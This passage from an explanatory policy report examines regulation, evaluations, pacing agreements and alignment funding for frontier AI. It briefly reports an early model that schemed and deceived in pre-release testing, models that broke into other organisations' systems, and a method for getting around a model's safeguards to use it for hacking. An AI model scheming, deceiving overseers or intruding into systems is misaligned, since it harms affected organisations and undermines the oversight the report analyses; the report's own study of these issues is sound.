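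Evaluators' findings have led developers to change models before launch. In 2025 Apollo Research, a London evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. The same year, testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

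Neither company said it had moved a launch date as a result. A one-day repair hardly requires a delay, and Anthropic might have planned the extra training anyway. Both cases are good evidence that outside tests make models safer, but they do little to show that the tests delay launches.

### What the laws require

Only some of the laws that apply to frontier developers allow officials to stop a model.

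| Law | What a developer must do | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report serious incidents | No |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, and report incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Disclose safety procedures and tests, report serious incidents | No |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Yes, in the EU market |
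| US export controls | Obtain a licence before giving foreigners access, if the Commerce Department requires one | Yes, in effect |

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the three state laws as transparency legislation, which Anthropic supported. He now wants the federal government to be able to block a model that fails third-party testing.

California's law requires covered developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But developers write their own frameworks and can change them if they publish their reasons. The law took effect in January 2026. A month later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and the law didn't prevent it.

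Legislators in California and New York had tried to go further. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. In each bill, the ban was the provision most likely to delay a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it, and the rewritten law left out the ban. Technology companies and investors had lobbied against both bills.

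The European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It has had this power only since August 2026, so it's too early to say how readily it will use it. An order would apply only in Europe, so the company could keep training and selling the model elsewhere. In an earlier case under a different law, Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in Italy at the end of March 2023. OpenAI's research went on as before, and the company restored access about four weeks later after adding privacy information and age checks.

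### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, a few days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, relied on a 2018 export control act that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. It covered foreigners inside the US as well as abroad, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers.

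The government was worried that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it for hacking. *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that a "trusted partner" had found a way to do so, and that CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, but confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the order.

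Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other models could also find. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 reduced the danger very little. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government hasn't published its evidence. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, so it had little commercial reason to invent a problem.

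In late June the department let more than 100 trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*. Tech Policy Press reports that the letter allowing this also restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. The department withdrew the order entirely on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had taken steps to address the risks, but neither side explained the technical changes at the time.

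Like the earlier hold on Mythos, the suspension kept a finished model from the public but didn't delay the world's best model. It affected the company's internal work more than most outside pressure does, because for about two weeks its foreign researchers couldn't lawfully use its newest models, though their American colleagues could. The restriction, like Anthropic's later 14-day wait, probably set back each affected researcher by only a few days.

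The order probably had more effect on later launches. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners when it launched the model at the end of June, though it warned that such oversight should not become the long-term default. This is one of the clearest cases of outside pressure delaying most customers' access to a model.

President Trump had also signed an executive order in June that invites developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* describes this as voluntary, but Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't take part. The review could delay a model that was ready for release by the full 30 days, but it might cause no delay if the company had already planned a month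 of its own testing. Either way, the company could keep using the model for its own research.

Members of Congress from both parties questioned how the department used its powers. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to the government making policy through private letters to individual companies rather than rules for everyone. Officials can use such letters to stop a safe model because its maker has displeased the president. His objection carries weight because a federal court later found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic in the dispute over military use of Claude.

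### Money on both sides

AI companies have spent heavily to influence Congress. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million on federal lobbying, compared with $1.53 million for OpenAI and $2.15 million for the chip company Nvidia, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $3.53 million, OpenAI $2.22 million and Google about $6.5 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Over the nine months, Anthropic, the company with the clearest safety mission, spent about 50% more than OpenAI.

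The totals don't show whether a company was lobbying for or against a measure. Anthropic's lobbyists discussed chip export controls and a child safety bill, among many other topics. OpenAI's lobbyists discussed safety oversight and protection from antitrust law for competitors that share information.

Much larger sums went into the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen, wanted light federal rules. Public First, whose donors include Amodei, wanted stricter ones. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit.

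| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

In these elections, Public First spent more than the network opposing regulation, contrary to the complaint of an activist quoted by Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, still lost the primary. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal records to put the two networks' spending on the race at $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum in the table.

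The win rates mean little, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that just 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the Democrats' victory as a warning to politicians who side with the industry. OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the campaign against Bores that Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million.

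Anthropic itself gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the Public First network, in two donations in February and July. Anthropic (2026) says the group can't use this money to influence elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that many people had assumed it would. The restriction is weaker than it looks, because if Anthropic pays for a group's public education, the group can put more of its other donations into campaigns. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

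None of this can have produced a federal law that delayed a model in 2026, because the winners don't take their seats until January 2027. Even then, opponents of regulation will have an easier job than supporters, because blocking a bill requires winning over far fewer people than passing one. A bill generally needs 60 votes in the Senate and a majority in the House, and the president can veto it.

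### How much of it is paperwork

A sceptic could say that outside pressure makes companies write more documents and changes nothing else. The state laws are the best evidence for this, since California and New York both considered banning the release of unreasonably dangerous models and ended up requiring disclosure instead. Many of the campaigners' successes are signatures, and evaluators mainly produce reports.

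The suspension of Fable 5 and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 are the best evidence against it, since customers had to wait. But the campaigns and state laws did little to cause either. The government acted on a finding about hacking that reportedly came from a large technology company, and it used an export law that predates GPT-2. Campaigners who want to slow AI down can cite the episode as proof that a government can stop a model, but they can't easily claim to have caused it.

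Disclosures can also prompt regulators to act. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, the Federal Trade Commission sent both companies formal demands for information about safety incidents. Amodei says transparency laws were always meant to gather evidence first, so that targeted rules could be written later. But writing those rules takes time. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and 14 months later there was still no federal law on frontier models. If models' time horizons double every four months, they grow about elevenfold in 14 months.

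Amodei's proposed power to block models would require an outside assessment, a fixed list of risks and protection against political favouritism. This would be slower and take far more paperwork than the Commerce Department needed for Lutnick's letter in June, but it would give companies grounds to challenge a bad decision and give the public some way to judge whether a decision was sound.

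## Agreements to slow down together

A company that slows down has to worry that its rivals won't. A joint agreement could remove that worry, but only if each company expected the others to keep it. In September 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk spoke in favour of pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. The accord their companies signed at the White House that month sets no limit on speed, and Google has released four frontier models since the four men spoke.

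### Two firms that can change speed

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A year of racing adds one unit to a firm's capability. The safety threshold, the highest capability that people know how to handle, rises at a constant rate *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the firms share a yearly risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove this risk until the threshold catches up.

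Before any disaster, a firm with capability *A* and a rival with capability *B* earns profit at the rate

exp(*αA* − *βB*)

where *α* is larger than *β*. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.3. A unit of its own capability then raises a firm's profit by 65%, and a unit of its rival's lowers it by 26%. If both advance by a unit, each earns 22% more.

Let the firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold. Let *g* be 0.5, let the firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and let the hazard above the threshold be a constant *λ*. If both firms pace, they advance exactly as fast as safety does. Their profits grow by 10% a year without any danger, and are worth

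1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5

years of today's profit. If both race, their profits grow by 20% a year, but the hazard reduces the value of the future in the same way as a higher discount rate. Racing is worth

1/(0.3 − 0.2 + *λ*) = 1/(0.1 + *λ*)

so the firms prefer pacing only if *λ* is above 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster a year. At 5% a year, racing is worth 6.7 and they race knowingly. They count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

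With a constant hazard, there are three regions:

| Hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 10% a year | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | 10% to 25% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 25% a year | Only pacing |

The limits differ because a firm deciding alone ignores the profit it takes from its rival. Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − *g* to a firm's speed. If both firms race, each one's profit grows faster by only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), since the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. If a firm is slightly ahead and decides alone, racing makes its profit grow faster by (1 − *g*)*α*. It would slow down for a while against a rival that never stopped racing only if the hazard were above that figure.

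### Why wanting to slow down isn't enough

At a hazard of 20% a year, each firm would rather both slow down than both race. The table shows what a firm gets if neither firm ever reacts to the other.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Firm races | 6.7 | 3.3 |

A firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and two firms that couldn't react to each other would both race, each getting a payoff of 3.3 instead of the 5 they would get if both slowed down. But real firms can react, so each can slow down for as long as the other does and race forever after any breach. Cheating would then get a firm only about 3.3, so it keeps to the agreement.

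But racing is just as stable. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps going gets a payoff of 1.8, because the rival still creates the danger and now takes more of the profit. Both firms may want to pace but race anyway because each expects the other to race. Slowing down first needn't be ruinous, though. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead lets its rival catch up, finds that the rival won't pace, and goes back to racing. It loses its lead but ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed down.

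Slowing down together is harder if the firms start late. Once capability is above the threshold, they have to stop until safety catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. At a hazard of 20%, the two firms in the example would accept a wait of up to about 1.6 years. If catching up would take longer, they would do better to keep racing.

The firms also have to agree on how large the danger is. A firm that puts the hazard at 5% values racing at 6.7 and pacing at 5, so it will race even if its rival puts the hazard at 20% and asks it to stop.

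Hidden progress makes an agreement weaker still. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when a firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm can therefore race in secret during the lag and keep its lead once the rival finds out and starts racing too. Pacing holds only up to a maximum lag, which can be calculated by putting the example's numbers into their formula.

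| Hazard a year | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5 | Pacing never holds |
| 11% | 4.8 | 5 | 4 months |
| 12% | 4.5 | 5 | 8 months |
| 15% | 4.0 | 5 | 22 months |
| 20% | 3.3 | 5 | 4.6 years |
| 30% | 2.5 | 5 | Any lag |

Secrecy is most harmful when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. If there is any delay before each firm can see the other slow down, they could also still both race, however great the hazard, because neither can make the world safer by slowing down unseen.

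The example has only two firms, and safety improves at the same rate whatever they spend on it. Its numbers are invented, so the lags are not estimates of how quickly OpenAI would have to catch Anthropic cheating, but they show why two companies that sincerely want to slow down might need inspectors.

### Where the incentive to race comes from

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides the incentive into parts in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026). He models a period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies chooses once how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, so a month of delay usually reduces the danger ahead.

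Finishing a month earlier is worth 0.25% to a company because it gets its money sooner. It is worth another 2.5% because the company becomes more likely to win the commercial prize that goes to the market leader. But its own speed causes only a third of the industry's danger. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if a month's delay by the whole industry would cut the total hazard by

3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%

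A rule that slowed all three companies equally wouldn't change any company's chance of winning, so a cut of 0.25% would be enough. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8 percentage points between these two figures, and the danger that each company leaves to the others accounts for the remaining 0.5.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
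| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| They race, but spend 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
| One company slows almost to a stop | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 6% |

The race to AGI takes 18 months, or 69 months under the strictest rule. When one company holds back alone, the other two slow down a little, but the world gets only 27% of the safety it would get if all three held back as much.

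These numbers depend on Gan's inputs. He set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on capability, so the large share he attributes to the contest partly reflects that choice. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If he starts from 25% instead, the race still ends in catastrophe 25% of the time, and the common rule lowers that to about 4%. The contest then explains 44% of the difference instead of 65%, averaged over the two orders in which he can remove the contest and the neglected danger. If people learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down.

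Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down wouldn't hold, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it sometimes would. They differ mainly because the companies in Gan's model choose their pace once and can't punish a rival that breaks the pledge. Real companies can change their pace, but they take months to notice that a rival has sped up and months more to respond, so they are somewhere between the two models.

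### What the proposals would bind companies to

| Proposal | Whom it binds | Who checks | What a defector gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing, since there is no promise to break |
| Embedded evaluators, Amodei's first step | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own word | The evaluators | Its progress stays secret |
| Amodei's five legal principles | Nobody yet, and US developers if Congress agrees | A regulator, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Days or weeks of faster research with each new model |
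| Altman and Brockman's limits | Nobody yet | The proposal doesn't say | A better model than rivals that stop at the limit |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | An outside auditor and a board committee | Lower safety costs, since there is no speed limit to break |
| US–China incident hotline | The two governments | Each decides what to report | An embarrassing accident stays secret |

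The employees who signed the letter asked for the least. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing, so they evidently thought those tools didn't exist yet. The letter may also make it a little harder for a company to break an agreement secretly, because it would have to hide this from staff who had publicly asked for one.

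In his September essay, Amodei set out three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has begun the first step, and the US–China hotline is a modest start on the third. His November essay proposes five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and the pacing of AI development.

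UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it. This would cover the months before release, when rivals can't see what a company has. The pacing principle comes closest to Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold. As WPXI quotes it, the law would block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security had improved to match. A regulator would therefore have to measure safety as well as capability, and nobody has a good scale for safety.

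### Evaluators as inspectors

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace. They would check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, evaluators help mainly by shortening the detection lag. If METR could tell Google what Anthropic was training, Anthropic would gain less by racing in secret, so an agreement could survive at lower levels of danger. METR spent about eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. In the worked example, an inspection that long would be only just quick enough to sustain an agreement at a hazard of 11% a year.

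The comparison with banks is generous to the AI companies, because a bank supervisor works for a regulator that can punish the bank, while METR can examine a company only if invited. Mowshowitz's explanation for why evaluators haven't received full access is that even a well-meaning company has trade secrets and finds such access expensive and annoying. Anthropic's heavy redactions were tolerable in METR's autumn study because it was voluntary. Under an agreement to slow down, similar redactions would be a problem, since a rival couldn't tell whether they protected a training method or hid a breach.

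An evaluator could avoid this by publishing only whether a company had trained or used anything above the agreed limit, and not how. The rivals would then have to trust the evaluator, which is easier if several of them use the same one. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model had no agreement to enforce.

Audits have a similar weakness. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's call for independent audits of risk reports, but he doesn't see how to specify a report that Meta, xAI or even Anthropic would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy. Amodei's principles leave most of the work of defining a good enough report to be done.

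### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's most specific proposal is a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would keep automated research from speeding itself up. It would also give people time to study each model first. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, but exempts safety research.

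A wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model would set researchers back by only 10 to 15 days if the model made them 20% faster, because they could keep working with the old one. If the new model doubled their speed, the wait would set them back by 30 to 45 days. A company whose models could build a successor in 14 days would need 74 to 104 days for each generation, five to seven times as long.

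A company that cheated would save the same amount of time. Cheating would also be fairly easy to hide, because nothing visible happens when an engineer uses a new model on the wrong project. An inspector would need the company's records of which model did what, and a rule for telling capability research from safety research. In Gan's model, three evenly matched companies each have a 33% chance of the commercial prize. A three-month head start would raise one company's chance to about 38%, and a year's to 55%. Skipping one wait wouldn't achieve much, but skipping one with every generation of models could.

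The penalty for breaking an agreement therefore matters as much as the inspection. UA.News quotes Amodei as saying that only a law can ensure wide compliance. Under a law, a fine or a ban on the resulting model could outweigh the benefit of a few weeks' lead, whereas a company that broke a voluntary promise would lose only its reputation and its rivals' willingness to hold back.

### OpenAI's measure of intelligence

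Altman and Brockman's essay proposes two shared rules. The first would limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and the limit would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second would require a company to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each capability threshold. They also said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and called on other leading developers to promise the same, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

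They pointed to OpenAI's own pause in September to explain why they want common rules. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI is in the same position as the firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model that would pace if it could see the other firm.

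To set the thresholds, OpenAI would mainly use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next fragments the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*n*)

and lower is better. A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. The measure is attractive because it changes smoothly as models improve and has no maximum score for a model to reach, as a test of 50 problems does.

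Companies would struggle to compare their results, however, because they divide text into fragments in different ways. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, 1 in 2³⁰⁰. A company that divides it into 100 fragments reports a perplexity of 8, and one that divides it into 150 reports 4, although the models predict equally well. Companies could fix that by measuring perplexity per letter on the same secret text. A harder problem is that perplexity misses improvements that come from reasoning step by step, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged. A company could stop at the perplexity limit and keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning. The other tests OpenAI would use alongside perplexity would have to detect those gains.

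OpenAI published its own perplexity scores over time, which rivals may find useful. But the scores come from the company's internal code and outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. The report adds that OpenAI didn't specify how anyone would enforce its proposed limits or what part governments might play.

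The most practical part of the proposal is the first threshold, which would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. A company that can't monitor its new model has its own reasons to stop, so it gives up less by agreeing to this rule than to a limit on intelligence.

### The White House Accord

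Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Gan describes four layers of control: each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, has an internal team make sure the controls work, hires an independent auditor or evaluator, and sets up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later, but it contains no penalties and doesn't require anyone to publish an audit.

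In Gan's model, the accord can't slow the race, because every company gains as much from speed as before. It can still reduce the danger. If the auditors got companies to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the companies would then race faster. Writing the four layers into law would make them binding but would still let each company choose its own speed.

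Gan's verdict on speed follows almost directly from the fact that the accord doesn't mention it. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests an indirect effect that he leaves out. An outside auditor who knows what each company is training could shorten the lag for a future agreement on pace. But the auditors would have to tell the other signatories or the public what they found, and the accord doesn't require that.

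### Agreement with China

Official contact with China is much more modest. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline for AI incidents and encourage further cooperation. A hotline might stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what anyone builds.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, the lag is the main difficulty, since neither country's developers are likely to let the other's evaluators work in their offices. They cite two proposals that would enforce restraint by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Such threats would give each side a strong reason to comply, but would also make a false alarm extremely dangerous.

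Amodei wants to negotiate while keeping export controls on chips, and he supports three bills to strengthen American control over chips. Mowshowitz also supports the bills, though he hasn't studied them in full, and thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei says. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part, a question Amodei avoids in his essays. An agreement that included China would remove Amodei's worry about authoritarian states getting ahead, but not his other reasons for opposing a pause, which are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

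### Competition law

American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, and an agreement to delay better models looks similar. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

Antitrust law leaves some room for such agreements. According to Gan, Justice Department guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and to work on industry standards, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. He thinks the government could treat standards for safety and research pace differently from agreements on price or output. It is unclear whether a cap on training would count as a safety standard. Even the accord's regular meetings, which are about safety controls rather than speed, may raise concerns, according to Crowell & Moring, a law firm Gan cites.

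The harm to customers is also hard to judge. They would wait longer for better models, but companies would meanwhile have more computing power to serve them, which might make existing models cheaper. Gan's model doesn't include prices, so he doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

The simplest solution is a law that sets the pace for everyone, because companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring with one another. Congress could also write a narrow exemption for agreements on training and safety. Without either, each company could still follow its own published rule, such as slowing down for as long as independent evaluators report that its rivals are doing the same. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't need a contract as long as they can see each other's progress. In practice, though, a public offer to slow down if a rival does the same is close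 enough to an agreement that most companies would want legal advice first.

### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules because they would keep competitors out. Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who agree on little else. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made the same charge within hours of Amodei's second essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that regulating companies with many lawyers would let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it.

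Most start-ups would never be subject to the rules Le Pogam objects to, because Amodei aims them at frontier models, and a video company that rents such a model doesn't train it. A waiting period would also restrict the leader most, since it applies to models that advance the frontier. A company that is catching up could use its own new model at once. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader holds back while the follower catches up. An incumbent that only wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to choose such a rule.

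A newcomer has to pay for audits, licensed tests and embedded evaluators as soon as it reaches the frontier. If these cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), they would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but 10% of the revenue of a challenger earning $500 million a year. A capability limit could also help incumbents, because customers have less reason to switch if nobody may sell a better model.

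In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures give incumbents a respectable argument for keeping competitors out, which they could make in good faith or bad, so people should be more suspicious of it. But Gan also finds that if every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. He describes this as an ideal. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

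Amodei has made two concessions that weaken the charge against Anthropic. He now wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued. A company seeking shelter from state laws and lawsuits would ask for the opposite. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had accepted that Congress could override state safety laws in exchange for a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

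Le Pogam's complaint about officials is harder to answer, because an agency that could extend a 90-day wait could do so to punish a company, as the government did to Anthropic in the dispute over military use of Claude. A fixed maximum wait, published reasons and a quick appeal to a court would limit the harm from such abuse, but they would also limit what the agency could do about a model that really was dangerous.

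## Who funds alignment research

Slowing AI down reduces the danger only if somebody uses the extra time to make it safer. AI companies, philanthropists and governments all pay for that work. Nobody publishes a total, and the available figures variously measure budgets, promised funding, shares of computing power and staff numbers. The largest philanthropic sums are reported in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and in OpenAI's March 2026 update on the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Mathur reports the staff transfer that Amodei announced in November, and Constantin (2026) gives a figure for computing power in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

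| Payer | Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, as a promise | Aligning AI much more capable than people |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | About 20% extra computing | Monitoring its own models |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | More than 100 staff, after dozens earlier | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million committed | Technical AI safety, security, and bringing people into the field |
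| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Same |
| OpenAI Foundation | Year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion planned | Disease research, jobs, "AI resilience" and community programmes |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2025–26 | About £66 million | The whole institute, including tests and advice to ministers |
| The Alignment Project | February 2026 | £27 million | Grants for alignment research, partly paid for by companies and charities |
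| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Fiscal year 2026 | Up to $10 million | Tests and standards |
| European AI Office | 2025 | About €9 million | Outside help with testing models under the AI Act |

Adding up the sums would count cancer research funding as alignment funding. It could also count some money twice, because funders give to one another's programmes.

If the two big philanthropies each spent $1 billion in a year, all of it on alignment, which is a generous upper limit, the total would be less than 3% of the roughly $71 billion that Anthropic alone owes in the first year of its contracts, mostly for computing. Anthropic raised $81 billion from its stock-market listing, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This comparison excludes the companies' own safety spending, which may well exceed everything that outsiders pay.

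### Why companies fund too little of it

A published alignment technique is a public good, like street lighting. One person can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to keep from people who haven't paid for it. Amodei relies on this when he says that other companies can adopt safety methods once Anthropic has published them. But a company that pays to develop a method and then publishes it gains no advantage over its rivals, which can use it for free.

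Suppose a research project costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. If the disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, the research is worth $1 billion to the world. A company that would bear 5% of the harm gets $50 million of that benefit, so it would lose money by paying for the project alone. Three such companies would gain $150 million between them, so they could split the cost and all come out ahead, but each would gain more if the other two paid. These figures are invented, and the gap between $50 million and $1 billion depends mostly on how much of the harm falls on people outside the company.

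Companies pay for a good deal of alignment work. Some of it improves the product, as human-feedback training did, and some keeps a company's own agents from breaking into other people's computers. Companies can also keep a method secret, which protects their advantage but wastes much of the method's benefit because other developers can't use it. The work most likely to go unfunded is research with no foreseeable commercial use and tests whose results a company might not like.

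### The 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to align AI far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing capacity it had already "secured", which was a fixed amount. Its capacity then grew, by its own account, from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. If "secured" meant the capacity it was using in 2023, the promise came to 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of its 2025 capacity. The word may also have covered capacity on order, which would make the promise larger. Either way, OpenAI could have kept its promise while devoting a shrinking share of its computing to alignment.

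OpenAI apparently didn't give its alignment team all the computing power it had promised. Fortune magazine reported in May 2024 that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and Leike wrote when he resigned that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after less than a year. The promise still had three years to run, so the company can say it never formally broke it, but the team meant to receive the chips no longer existed.

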